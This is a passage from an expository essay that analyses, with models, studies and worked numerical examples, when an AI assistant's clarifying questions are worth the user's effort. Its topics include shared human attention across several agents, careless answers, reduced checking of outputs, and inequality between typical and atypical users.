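Timings allow a rough estimate of one part of the price, the person's time. For someone who values their time at £12 an hour, 7.1 seconds are worth about 2.4p. If a correct landlord letter is worth £10 to that person, a price of 3 per question corresponds to 15 minutes per answer. That is plausible if the tenant has to track down a flatmate, but far too long for a click. If only time mattered, the assistant should ask about almost any detail that has a reasonable chance of changing the letter.

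### When the price changes from question to question

Dong and colleagues assume that every question is equally burdensome, and defend this as a reasonable first approximation. The product search study gives some reason to think that later questions are more burdensome. When the system corrected participants' mistakes, they answered 11.4 questions per product on average. Most (77%) said they stopped because they had found the product, while 14% said they were tired and 7% said the questions were irrelevant. When the system used their own answers, 12% of which were wrong, the average rose to 21 questions, and 38% said they stopped because they had found the product, 34% because they were tired, and 22% because the questions were irrelevant.

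People may stop because they are tired, or because after 20 questions without success they expect less from the next one. They showed no sign of becoming careless, since the share of wrong answers stayed roughly constant through the conversations. But those who tired quickly had already left, so the later answers came from the more patient participants.

When a question interrupts other work, the first one is more disruptive than those that follow. Someone who has already stopped to answer one question can answer a second without stopping again.

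To see how this affects the stopping rule, suppose a request for an itinerary leaves six separate yes/no details open. Each is equally likely to be yes or no and is worth 5 if the assistant gets it right, so each answer adds 2.5 to the expected value. The table compares three ways of dividing a total answering burden of 12 among the six questions.

| Price of each question in turn | Best number to ask | Net gain over guessing | Number asked under the one-step rule |
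|---|---|---|---|
| 2 each time | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75, 3.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4.5, then 1.5 each time | 6 | 3 | 0 |

When each question burdens the user more than the last, the assistant should stop after four. If it assumed a constant burden of 2 per question, it would ask all six, and the user would gain 3 instead of 4. The one-step rule works well here because once a question isn't worth the burden, no later one will be.

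When most of the burden on the user comes from the first question, the one-step rule fails even if the details are independent. The first answer is worth 2.5, but getting it imposes a burden of 4.5, so the assistant never asks. Yet once it has interrupted the user, every further question is worth asking. The interruption is worthwhile only if at least four details are open. With two open details, an assistant that assumed a burden of 2 for every question would ask about both and leave the user worse off by 1 than if it had guessed.

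The order of the questions' burdens on the user matters less for the landlord letter, because the assistant usually needs both answers or neither. The user is left with 4 whether the burdens are 2 and then 4 or 4 and then 2. A steeper rise can change the best plan. If the first question has a burden of 1 and the second has a burden of 6, the best plan is to ask one question and guess the other detail, for a net value of 4. Asking both leaves 3, and asking neither leaves 2.5. When both questions have the same burden, asking exactly one is never best.

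### Poor questions and helpful ones

The effort of answering also depends on how good the question is. In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people look up information with a search engine that showed some of them a question above the results. For someone planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington, a good question listed several places called Bellevue and asked which one they meant, while a poor question asked what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Participants clicked an answer to about 63% of the good questions and 26% of the poor ones.

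People who saw no questions rated their satisfaction at 3.33 out of 5 on average. The average was also 3.33 for sessions with two good questions, but 2.97 for sessions with two poor ones. A good question after a poor one barely helped, with an average of 3.04. These differences are small compared with the variation between sessions, so they are only suggestive.

Sessions with questions lasted about two minutes, compared with 67 seconds for those without. This comparison exaggerates the burden, because a new question appeared with each search and a session needed at least two questions to count in the first group. Short sessions therefore counted only in the group without questions.

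Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, while poor and mediocre ones did harm. An assistant that can't ask a good question may therefore do better to ask none, even if the missing detail matters.

*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024), which defines a useful question as one that leads to higher satisfaction, found that longer questions and those about a specific aspect of the search tended to satisfy users more. The extra words may take longer to read but make the question easier to answer.

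Search engine logs cover far more people but contain no direct measure of effort. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) instead uses signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a result quickly or rewording a query within a few minutes. These signs suggest that a search went badly, but they don't show how much of the trouble came from answering a question.

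A question can also benefit users directly by raising something they hadn't considered. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, each option came with an advantage and a drawback, so participants learned about the trade-off before they saw a recommendation. They rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness. Compared with participants who got no questions, they felt they had fewer criteria to track, and they asked for changes based on personal preference after 11% of responses instead of 19%. They also spent less time reviewing the responses, though they may have skipped some necessary checks.

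These results may mean that questions help people think, but they could also arise because the recommendations followed the participants' answers. If questions do help people think, the assistant should subtract that benefit from the burden of answering. Suppose each question about the landlord letter has a burden of 4 for the tenant but also brings up something worth 1 to them, such as a need to talk to the flatmate. The net burden is then 3, and both questions become worth asking. If the benefit is larger than the burden, a question is worth asking even if the answer can't change the letter.

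### Answering a question or searching again

Answering questions can save users other work. Aliannejadi and colleagues used their timings to simulate more than 12 million searches. The simulated users wanted a certain number of relevant pages and could write queries, read results and answer questions. The table shows the average time they needed with the best combination of these actions.

| Relevant pages wanted | Time without questions | Time with questions before the results | Best number of questions per query |
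|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 s | 89 s | 1 |
| 5 | 338 s | 209 s | 5 |
| 9 | 791 s | 407 s | 5 |

A simulated user looking for a single page saves only 7 seconds by answering one question. When the user needs nine pages, questions nearly halve the total time, because better queries return more relevant results. The saving shrinks if answers take twice as long. It also shrinks if queries become quicker to write, because users can then easily try another one. The simulated users never tire or resent a bad question, so the results are best read as an estimate of time alone.

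In *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022) treat the same choice as an economic problem. In their model, the user wants to reach a given level of benefit at the lowest total cost of writing queries, answering questions and reading results. They conclude that the system should ask fewer questions when answering takes more effort, and more when writing queries takes more effort. Questions that hardly improve the query aren't worth asking, while a very good one may make further questions unnecessary. The model gives only the direction of these effects, and they say researchers still need to estimate the costs from real users.

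### Several assistants, one person

A question is a greater burden when others are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who oversees several assistants, each with its own task. Each assistant doesn't know one requirement of its task, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records for the requirement, ask the person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. In each period, the person is available with probability a and can answer one question.

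The model has three costs of asking. The **submission fee** covers the interruption and applies as soon as the assistant sends a question. The **answer fee**, f, covers the person's time and applies only if they answer. The **delay cost**, d, applies in every period until the task is finished. If the assistant finds the requirement while waiting, it can withdraw the question and avoid the answer fee, but the interruption has already happened.

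Each search has a cost, s, and may fail. Let p be the probability that the requirement is in the records, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

This probability falls with each failure, because the records look less and less likely to contain the answer. For an assistant with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that the best plan uses two thresholds. Before asking, the assistant searches until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then sends its question. After asking, it keeps searching whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

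q(k) · (f + d/a) > s

A successful search saves the answer fee and an average wait of 1/a periods. The submission fee doesn't appear in this condition because the assistant can no longer avoid it.

In the paper's example, f = d = 1, a = 0.5, s = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5. The chance that a search succeeds starts at 30% and falls to 2.2% after five failures, when a waiting assistant stops searching. The submission fee affects only when the assistant asks. With a fee of 1.5 or less, it asks at once and searches while it waits. It asks after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if the fee is 8, and after six if the fee is 60.

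Having other work to do can make an assistant ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the person has a 50% chance of having to answer a question. Adding one period of other work raises that chance to 75%, even though the assistant follows the best plan in both cases. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that an assistant uses someone's attention well.

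When two assistants need answers from the same person, one has to wait. Wang and colleagues call the extra expected cost the pairwise price of shared attention. If neither assistant can find the answer itself or has other work to do, this price is the smaller of their two delay costs divided by *a*, the fraction of the time the person is available. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 per period and the person is available half the time, the person should answer the more urgent question first. The other assistant then waits two extra periods on average, which adds 2 to the total cost.

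The total rises quickly because every pair of waiting questions adds to it. If the person is available a quarter of the time and every task has a delay cost of 1, two waiting questions add 4 to the total, three add 12 and ten add 180.

The best order also depends on what else is in the queue. In another of the paper's examples, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because the assistant working on A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for the third task.

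Wang and colleagues simulated 864 sets of three or four tasks to test a policy that adds up these pairwise costs. Its average cost was 0.07% above the best possible, compared with 1.24% for a similar policy that ignored competition between tasks and 31% for one that always asked and never searched. Competition matters more when there are more tasks, and with 48 tasks, accounting for it reduced the cost by 12%.

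In another experiment, language models carried out sets of four purchasing tasks with a scripted person. When searches were expensive and the person was available a quarter of the time, the policy reduced the number of questions per set from 4.0 to 3.0 and reduced the cost by 11% on average, though the saving varied widely across the ten sets. When searches were expensive and the person was always available, the policy made no difference.

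The researchers chose the fees in these tests, so the results don't show how much an interruption burdens a real person. The model also has no default output, so an assistant must obtain the missing requirement before it can finish. The model can therefore determine when to ask about a detail, but not whether it is worth asking about. Wang and colleagues suggest letting the assistant guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong.

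They also point out that people often check in and answer several questions in one session. The first question of each session would then cause most of the interruption, as in the last row of the itinerary table. An assistant with one minor question could hold it until another assistant had a more important one to ask.

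## Users who ration their own effort

Users decide how much to write in a request, how carefully to answer a question and how closely to check the result. Each of these takes attention, so a user can be rationally inattentive, like the agent in Sims's model. The assistant therefore has to allow for the effort the user chooses to make, as well as the effort its questions require.

### How much to tell the assistant

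In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model the first of these decisions. Their user wants something that is a matter of taste, such as a news article with a particular political slant. The number θ represents the user's ideal version and is normally distributed across the population with mean μ and variance σ². The assistant knows this distribution and produces the average version, μ, if the user gives no further information.

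The user knows θ but can convey it only approximately. The assistant receives a message s, which equals θ plus random noise, and the user can reduce the noise by putting more effort into prompts, replies and edits. Let ξ be the share of the prior variance that the message removes, as in the earlier example of a manager setting a price. The assistant produces ξs + (1 − ξ)μ, a weighted average of the message and the default. If the user's ideal version is a distance d from the average, the user's expected loss is

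(1 − ξ)²d² + ξ(1 − ξ)σ² + (λ/2) · ln(1/(1 − ξ))

The first two terms sum to the expected squared error. One comes from the pull towards the average and the other from the noise in the message. The last term is λ times the mutual information between the user's taste and the message. The user can also do the task alone, which produces exactly θ but takes a fixed amount of effort, Γ.

Users whose tastes are close to the average say nothing and accept the default, those further away explain what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes work without the assistant. The table shows the solution for σ² = λ = Γ = 1.

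| Distance from the average | Best choice | Variance removed (ξ) | Squared error | Cost of communicating or working alone | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | Explain | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 1.4 | Explain | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Work alone | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With these numbers, 61% of people accept the default, 24% explain what they want and 15% work alone. Total loss rises with distance from the default, so people with the most unusual tastes do worst overall. But the people whose output ends up furthest from what they wanted have moderately unusual tastes, at the edge of the group that accepts the default.

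A slightly informative message reduces the squared error at the rate 2d² − σ² and raises the cost at the rate λ/2, so here it is worth sending only if d is more than about 0.87. A user at 0.85 therefore says nothing and is left with the whole gap between their taste and the default. A user at 1 has enough to gain from explaining, and ends up with a smaller error than the user at 0.85. Users nearer the average also say nothing, but the default suits them better.

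Castro and colleagues show that if everyone uses the assistant, the outputs vary less than people's tastes do, even though nobody in the model makes a mistake. If the assistant is wrong about the average taste, users who say nothing get outputs that are off by the full amount of that error.

### An effort the user has already declined

The model suggests an objection to asking questions at all. The user at 0.5 knows the default isn't ideal and has decided it is good enough. If the assistant made every user communicate enough to remove half the variance, this user's loss would rise from 0.25 to 0.66. Even the output would be slightly worse, because the noise in the message would outweigh the information. Someone who leaves a detail out of a request may likewise have judged it not worth stating, in which case the assistant would be asking for effort they have already declined to make.

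An omission is also evidence about what the user wants. The assistant in the model ignores this evidence because it uses a message's precision only to decide how much to trust the message. If a user says nothing, what they want must be within 0.87 of the average. Among these users, the default has an average squared error of 0.23, compared with 1 for the whole population. An assistant that ignored their silence would overestimate how much learning exactly what they want would improve the output, by a factor of more than four.

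The same reasoning applies to the landlord letter, which is worth 10 if both details are right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the assistant knows that the tenant is renewing, and half of all tenants want the letter written on behalf of a flatmate too. Of those who do, 70% say so in their request. Of those who don't, 10% say that they are writing only for themselves. If a tenant says neither, the probability that they want the flatmate included falls from 50% to 25%. A letter for the tenant alone is then worth 7.5 on average instead of 5, and the value of asking falls from 5 to 2.5. If each question subtracts 3 from the payoff, the assistant should no longer ask.

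This inference depends on who wrote the request. If tenants of this kind mention a flatmate only 20% of the time when they want one included, silence only lowers the probability that they want this to 47%. The question is still worth 4.7, so the assistant should ask.

People make this kind of adjustment. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard instructions from two speakers, one of whom left out adjectives that listeners needed. Participants then read new instructions and attributed the ones that lacked needed adjectives to that speaker, even when the missing adjectives were different from those left out before. They had apparently learned how informative the speaker tended to be.

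Language models may be slower to adjust. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models received incomplete building instructions. When the speaker's omissions were meaningful, the models filled the gaps as intended in 89% to 98% of cases. When feedback suggested that this reading was probably wrong, Claude still chose it 92% of the time, GPT 79% and Gemini 70%. Some people also persist, though others start to vary their guesses. An assistant that persists in this way would read too much into what a careless user leaves out.

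### Why asking can still help

The objection is strongest if users know what they want, can predict what the assistant will do without being told, and find answering a question no easier than volunteering the same detail. Each of these assumptions can fail. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that the second fits experienced users better, and they limit their model to tasks that users already know how to do.

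In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether answering questions is easier than other ways of conveying preferences. They recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, deciding which email addresses a website should accept, and judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others described their preferences in a short paragraph or labelled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases. Its predictions were often better when it had asked questions, and participants reported that answering took about as much effort as the alternatives, or less.

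In the model of Castro and colleagues, easier communication means a lower λ. As λ falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, the share of people for whom saying nothing is best falls from 61% to 54% and then to 34%. A tenant who didn't think the flatmate was worth writing a sentence about may therefore be willing to click "both of us". This argument fails if answering a question takes as much effort as volunteering the information. In *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026), for example, the user's effort depends only on how much the assistant learns, so answering a question takes as much effort as volunteering the same information.

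The experiment by Li and colleagues also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because everyone in it had agreed to spend time communicating their preferences. It compared ways of doing so and didn't let participants say nothing and accept a default.

Users may also leave out a detail because they don't realise it matters. Yang and colleagues consider this at least as likely as indifference when developers write prompts for AI applications. The three models they tested, none newer than o3-mini, reliably met 41% of requirements that the prompt didn't state. The models did well on formatting (71%) but badly on requirements that apply only in certain situations (23%), such as warning travellers about the weather. They also met 65% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts without being given them. Developers had apparently included instructions the models didn't need, which suggests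 that even professionals find it hard to tell what they can safely leave out.

Users sometimes leave out a preference because they haven't formed it yet. *DimSteer* (2026) draws on Paul Slovic's argument that people often form preferences only when they encounter options and trade-offs. Someone writing an email may never think to ask for a less deferential tone, but may recognise that they want one when they see it. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds this idea into a formal model. The user in this model can state only requirements they have already formed, but may adopt another if the assistant asks about it or shows an example. Participants in the experiment by Li and colleagues likewise said the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated.

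A user who hasn't formed a preference may not be able to answer a question about it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) includes a conversation with a shopper who wants a simple A-line dress without a hood or pockets. GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions, eight of them before checking the catalogue. It asked about pockets repeatedly, and the shopper could answer only some of the questions. The assistant learned much faster once it described particular dresses, because the descriptions showed the shopper which other features mattered. For such users, questions that present concrete options are likely to work better than requests for a specification.

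### When answers are careless

A user who is willing to answer may still not answer carefully. The earlier calculations assumed that every answer was right. Park and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model, where the output follows each answer exactly.

Suppose each answer about the landlord letter is right 90% of the time. After two answers, both details are right with probability 0.81, so the letter is worth 8.1 on average. If each question takes effort worth 3, asking both leaves 2.1, compared with 4 if the answers were perfect. Guessing leaves 2.5, so the assistant should ask nothing. The most effort per question at which asking both is worthwhile falls from 3.75 to 2.8. If the effort stays at 3, each answer has to be right more than 92% of the time for asking both to beat guessing.

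A careless answer can be a rational choice. *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers* (2025) applies Sims's entropy cost to a yes/no decision that a person gets right with probability q. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the attention costs

λ · [ln 2 + q · ln q + (1 − q) · ln(1 − q)]

Going from a coin toss to 90% accuracy takes 0.37λ of effort, and going from 90% to certainty takes almost as much, 0.33λ. Each extra percentage point takes more effort than the last, so a user with little at stake will stop short of certainty. For example, someone who gains 2.2λ from a correct answer would choose to be right 90% of the time.

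Measured error rates vary widely. In the product search study by Zou and colleagues, 12% of answers were wrong and 10% were "not sure" when the system used answers as given, while 17% were wrong in the version that corrected mistakes. On a similar task, the 21 crowd workers in *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) gave 95% right answers and 1.5% wrong ones, and the other 3.5% were "not sure".

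This difference is large enough to change the decision about the landlord letter. If the assistant guesses whenever the tenant isn't sure, asking both questions at a price of 3 has a net value of 0.9 with the 12% error rate and 3.4 with the 1.5% rate. Tenants probably make fewer mistakes about their own lease than shoppers make about a product assigned to them. Zou and colleagues found that a few questions received most of the wrong answers, so an assistant can also avoid some errors by choosing its questions well.

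An honest "not sure" does less harm than a wrong answer because the assistant knows it has learned nothing. Suppose the tenant is right 90% of the time and says "not sure" the other 10%. If the assistant stops asking when the first reply is "not sure", it nets 3.1, which is better than guessing from the start. A "not sure" button can therefore make a question worth asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant with simulated users who brushed off a fifth of its requests for clarification, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." Although the assistant's internal model of the user didn't include this behaviour, it was still more accurate than the other methods when it had to commit to one answer, with both a small language model and a larger one. With the small model, its accuracy held up even as the share of brush-offs rose to 90%, while assistants that relied on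 ordinary prompting became less accurate. The test didn't include confident wrong answers from users, which are harder to detect than obvious non-answers like these.

### What users stop checking

Questions can also affect how much attention users give to the output. Zheng and colleagues tested this in their smart lock experiment, in which half of the 180 participants answered two questions before each recommendation. Each participant worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat or arranging a group dinner.

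Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference, such as the smart lock's one-week deadline and the choice of who would install it. Participants saw three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The recommendations always followed the preferences people had given in their answers, so a participant who chose to install the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so with a bracket that took two weeks to arrive.

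| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81 s | 60 s |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

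All these differences were statistically significant. People who answered questions were also more satisfied, but they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They pointed out the fault in 30% of faulty recommendations, compared with 38% for the other group, and 40% said afterwards that they had noticed it, compared with 50% for the other group. Neither of these last two differences was significant, so the evidence that people accepted more faulty recommendations is stronger than the evidence that they noticed fewer faults.

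The effect appeared mostly in the topics the assistant had asked about. Among people who answered questions, 60% accepted a recommendation with a fault in one of those topics, and 43% accepted one with a fault elsewhere, close to the 39% for people who got no questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations that their experiment can't distinguish. Answering a question may make people feel that the topic is settled, or a paragraph that follows their choice may look more carefully considered than it is.

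Some of this saving in effort is useful. When the recommendation was correct, people who had answered questions made fewer unnecessary requests for changes. Checking less is also rational when the output is more likely to be right. But here the questions only made the recommendations fit people's preferences better. Two out of three recommendations broke a requirement in both groups, so participants had no good reason to check the requirements less carefully.

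The stopping rule omits this effect because it treats the value of the output as fixed once the assistant has produced it, but that value also depends on whether the user catches the assistant's mistakes. Let e be the probability that the output contains a mistake the answers won't prevent, h the amount by which the questions raise the probability that the user accepts it, and L the loss if they do. The assistant should subtract both the effort of answering and e · h · L from the value of asking.

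For example, suppose two questions about a purchase would improve its expected value by 3 and take 2 units of effort to answer. Under the usual rule, the assistant should ask them. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the recommendation breaks a requirement, and buying the wrong thing loses the user 100. If acceptance of faulty recommendations rises by 13 percentage points, as it did in the experiment, the reduced checking adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.13 × 100 = 1.3. This is more than the net gain of 1, so the user is better off without the questions. The assistant should also count any time the questions save the user in reading and revising, which would offset part of this loss.

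The 13-point figure is only a rough guide. Participants sent a prewritten request and weren't affected by the result. People spending their own money might check more carefully. Everyone got either two questions or none, so the experiment can't show whether a third question would reduce checking further.

The assistant can reduce the loss by lowering e. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it should check its output more thoroughly on the topics it asked about, where users are least likely to catch a mistake. They also propose that the assistant tell users which requirements it has verified, or ask them afterwards to compare the plan with a requirement that matters. Asking users to check would restore some of the lost scrutiny, but it also takes their attention, so it is worthwhile only where a mistake would be serious.

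## One rule for many different users

An assistant that knows nothing about a particular user must treat them like everyone else who sends the same request. A number of questions that works well on average may then work badly for people with unusual tastes. Park and colleagues model this problem with an assistant that decides how many questions to ask before it produces anything.

### Two clusters of users

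In the model, a request leaves n yes/no preferences open, and users fall into two clusters. For example, visitors to a city might want either an expensive trip or a cheap one, and each preference is whether they want a particular expensive activity. The typical answers are all yes in one cluster and all no in the other. Each of a user's preferences differs from their cluster's typical answer with probability p < 1/2, so a visitor on a tight budget may still want one expensive dinner.

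The assistant knows p and the size of each cluster, but it can't ask users which cluster they belong to. They may not know, or may not want to discuss their finances. Instead it asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs the user as much as a wrong guess. Since a guess is right at least half the time anyway, a question is worth asking only if the answer also improves the assistant's other guesses.

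Suppose the clusters are the same size. With no questions, each guess is right half the time, so expected utility is n/2. After one question, the assistant should guess that every other preference matches the answer. A match occurs if both preferences follow the cluster or both depart from it, so expected utility is

(n − 1) · [(1 − p)² + p²]

With n = 10 and p = 0.1, this is 9 × 0.82 = 7.38, compared with 5 for asking nothing. With p = 0.4 it is 9 × 0.52 = 4.68, so the assistant should guess without asking. Asking and guessing do equally well at p = 1/3. For any n, this limit is ½ − 1/(2√(n − 1)). It rises from 0.15 with three preferences to 0.41 with 30, because one answer informs more guesses when there are more preferences.

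A second question does not improve the other guesses. If the two answers agree, the assistant guesses as it would have after the first. If they disagree, its odds return to 50/50. A third answer can break the tie, but with p = 0.1, three questions are better than one only if there are at least 32 preferences.

### When most users are alike

Suppose 90% of users belong to one cluster, with n = 10 and p = 0.05. An assistant that asks nothing will produce what the majority wants.

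| | Majority user | Minority user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| One question for everyone | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

One question would raise a minority user's expected utility by more than 7 but lower each majority user's by more than 1. Majority users outnumber minority users nine to one, so the question would lower average expected utility, and an assistant that maximises that average asks no questions.

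By the same logic, when p = 0 and one answer reveals the cluster, asking is worthwhile only if guessing would lead to more than one mistake on average. With a 10% minority, that means more than ten open preferences. Park and colleagues find that with three or six preferences and a 10% minority, asking nothing is best at every value of p.

If p is 0.1 or more, a single answer can't improve the assistant's other guesses. At p = 0.1, an answer typical of the minority raises the probability that the user belongs to it from 10% to only 50%, so the assistant has no reason to abandon the majority's itinerary. Minority users bear the loss because they can neither volunteer information nor do the task alone. Users in the model of Castro and colleagues can do both, and in that model people with moderately unusual tastes get the worst output.

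Simulations suggest that the majority's answer can be hard to improve on, on average. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that had learned from other users' profiles which preferences tend to go together. Its simulated users wanted explanations in different styles, such as formal or conversational. On a scale where a generic answer scores 0 and one based on the user's full preferences scores 100, answers written for the average user scored 72 to 82, depending on the subject. Asking five questions added only 4 to 6 points. Without the learned correlations, questions improved on these answers very slowly, which supports the idea that a question's value comes mainly from what it reveals about other preferences. The scores are averages, so they don't show how much of the gain went to atypical users.

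### Adding an aversion to inequality

To give more weight to users who do badly, Park and colleagues replace average utility with

W = E[U^(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

where γ measures aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 this is the average. As γ approaches 1, it ranks policies by the average logarithm of utility, and as γ grows without limit, only the worst-off users count.

Suppose one policy gives nine in ten users a utility of 9 and the rest a utility of 1, while another gives every user 7. The table shows the level of utility that, if every user received it, would be as good as the first policy.

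| Aversion (γ) | Equal utility that would be as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 |

The first policy is better at an aversion of 0 or 1, and the second is better at 2 or more.

Inequality aversion also changes how the assistant fills in preferences it hasn't asked about. With equal clusters, ten preferences, p = 0.1 and no questions, an all-expensive itinerary matches an average of 9 preferences for half the users and 1 for the other half. An inequality-averse assistant instead chooses five expensive activities and five cheap ones, which match an average of 5 preferences for both groups.

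At first, the best number of questions rises with aversion. With 25 preferences and p = 0.1, asking one question maximises average utility, but the answer points to the wrong cluster for 10% of users, who get an average utility of 2.4, compared with 21.6 for the rest. Three answers would point to the wrong cluster for 2.8% of users, and five for about 0.9%. Park and colleagues find that the best number in this case is four at an aversion of 2 and six at an aversion of 5. With aversion, even numbers can be useful because a tie is a signal for the assistant to mix.

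At an aversion of 10, however, the best number of questions falls to two, and at higher aversion it falls to zero. Because a question lowers U as much as a wrong guess does, U is the number of correct guesses, and a preference the assistant asks about adds nothing to it. A user for whom every guess is wrong gets 0 however many questions they answer, and at extreme aversion the best number of questions is the one that leaves the fewest such users. With ten preferences, p = 0.1 and a mixed itinerary, there are about 6 in a million if the assistant asks nothing. Each question doubles this number, up to five questions, because it doubles the number of possible sets of answers, and for each set one combination of preferences makes all the remaining guesses wrong.

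### The sushi test

Park and colleagues tested the model on real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Toshihiro Kamishima collected the rankings by surveying 5,000 people, according to PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014). The test counts a person's top two kinds as "yes" and the other eight as "no". The assistant first asks about the kinds that reveal the most about the rest, then guesses the most likely answers for the others. Each question carries a penalty of 0.3, and each wrong guess still carries a penalty of 1.

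Asking four questions maximised average utility, and asking one or two was no better than asking none. The best number of questions never fell as aversion rose. It was nine at an aversion of 5, and at 10 the assistant did best to ask about all ten kinds.

The lower burden of answering explains most of this difference from the theory. If each question lowers the user's utility by c and every guess is wrong, the user's utility after k questions is (1 − c)k. This is always 0 at c = 1, but at c = 0.3 it rises by 0.7 with each question, so asking about everything guarantees each user 7. The fall to zero questions thus depends on the assumption that answering is at least as bad as a wrong guess. In the itinerary example, an extremely averse assistant would ask all ten questions even at c = 0.9. Every user would then get a utility of 1, instead of an average of 5 from the mixed itinerary, for the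 sake of those 6 users in a million.

The results at high aversion also depend on how the test guesses the answers to questions the assistant doesn't ask. Everyone has exactly two favourites, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "no" for all ten kinds would make two mistakes for every user. Each user would get 8, which is better than the 7 they get from answering ten questions. The tenth question is also unnecessary, because the first nine answers reveal the last. An assistant that used this fact would leave everyone with 7.3 after nine questions, so the test's guesses can't have made full use of the answers. The test shows that the best number of questions can depend on aversion, but it is weak evidence that protecting sushi eaters with unusual tastes requires nine or ten.

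### The average or the atypical user

The classic argument for maximising the average is a theorem by John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) summarises. If individuals and society both choose consistently between risky prospects, and society treats everyone alike and is indifferent whenever every individual is, then society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. In the example with a 10% minority, someone who didn't know which cluster they would be in would choose the policy that asks nothing, which has an expected utility of 8.6.

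This argument is strongest when the same person is typical in some requests and atypical in others, because everyone then gains over many requests from the policy with the higher average. The formula for W doesn't account for this, because it counts a bad result in one conversation as inequality even if the same user does well in the next. But Park and colleagues point out that preferences may be tied to income, race or gender. If so, the same people get the wrong itinerary, tone and picture each time, and a higher average doesn't help them. Some aversion to inequality then seems justified.

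How much is harder to say. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) asked Americans to choose between programmes that would add different numbers of healthy years to the lives of the richest and poorest fifths of the population. Among the 440 people who answered consistently, the median aversion to inequality was 9.1, but a third preferred to give more to the rich. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) found a median of 10.95.

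These figures don't transfer easily to clarifying questions, though they make 5 and 10 look reasonable. The American survey assumed 58 healthy years for the poorest fifth and 72 for the richest. At an aversion of 9.1, a small gain for the poorest fifth then counts about seven times as much as the same gain for the richest. For users with utilities of 1 and 9, the same aversion gives a factor of about 480 million. If having any itinerary at all added 10 to everyone's utility, the factor would fall to about 145. A designer therefore can't choose γ sensibly without first deciding what a utility of zero means.

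A language model given the choice would probably favour the total. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), 20 models distributed tasks among members of a simulated community, and most put group output first, which led to severe inequality.

An assistant can help atypical users without lowering the average if it can direct its questions to them. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied the related choice of whose preferences to ask about when collecting training data for an assistant. They used simulated people, and their budget covered questions on a fifth of the comparisons. Even when their method maximised average accuracy, the worst-served tenth gained slightly more than the average person, because AI predictions of their preferences contained more errors to correct. Changing the aim to an aversion of 6 improved accuracy for that tenth by less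 than 0.3 percentage points.

The itinerary assistant could do something similar if the wording of a request contained a clue to the user's group. Suppose 80% of majority users mention a hotel chain that only 10% of minority users mention. If the assistant asks its one question only when the chain is missing, 27% of users have to answer. The average for minority users then rises from 0.5 to 7.4, and the overall average from 8.6 to 9.0. The model of Park and colleagues doesn't include this option, because every user in it gets the same number of questions.

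### What the model assumes

The assistant in the model knows exactly how preferences vary across the population. An assistant that underestimates the size of the minority may wrongly decide not to ask. In the example with ten preferences and p = 0.05, asking one question raises the average once the minority exceeds about 15% of users. If the minority is 25% of users but the assistant believes it is 10%, the assistant asks nothing, and users get 7.3 on average instead of 8.1.

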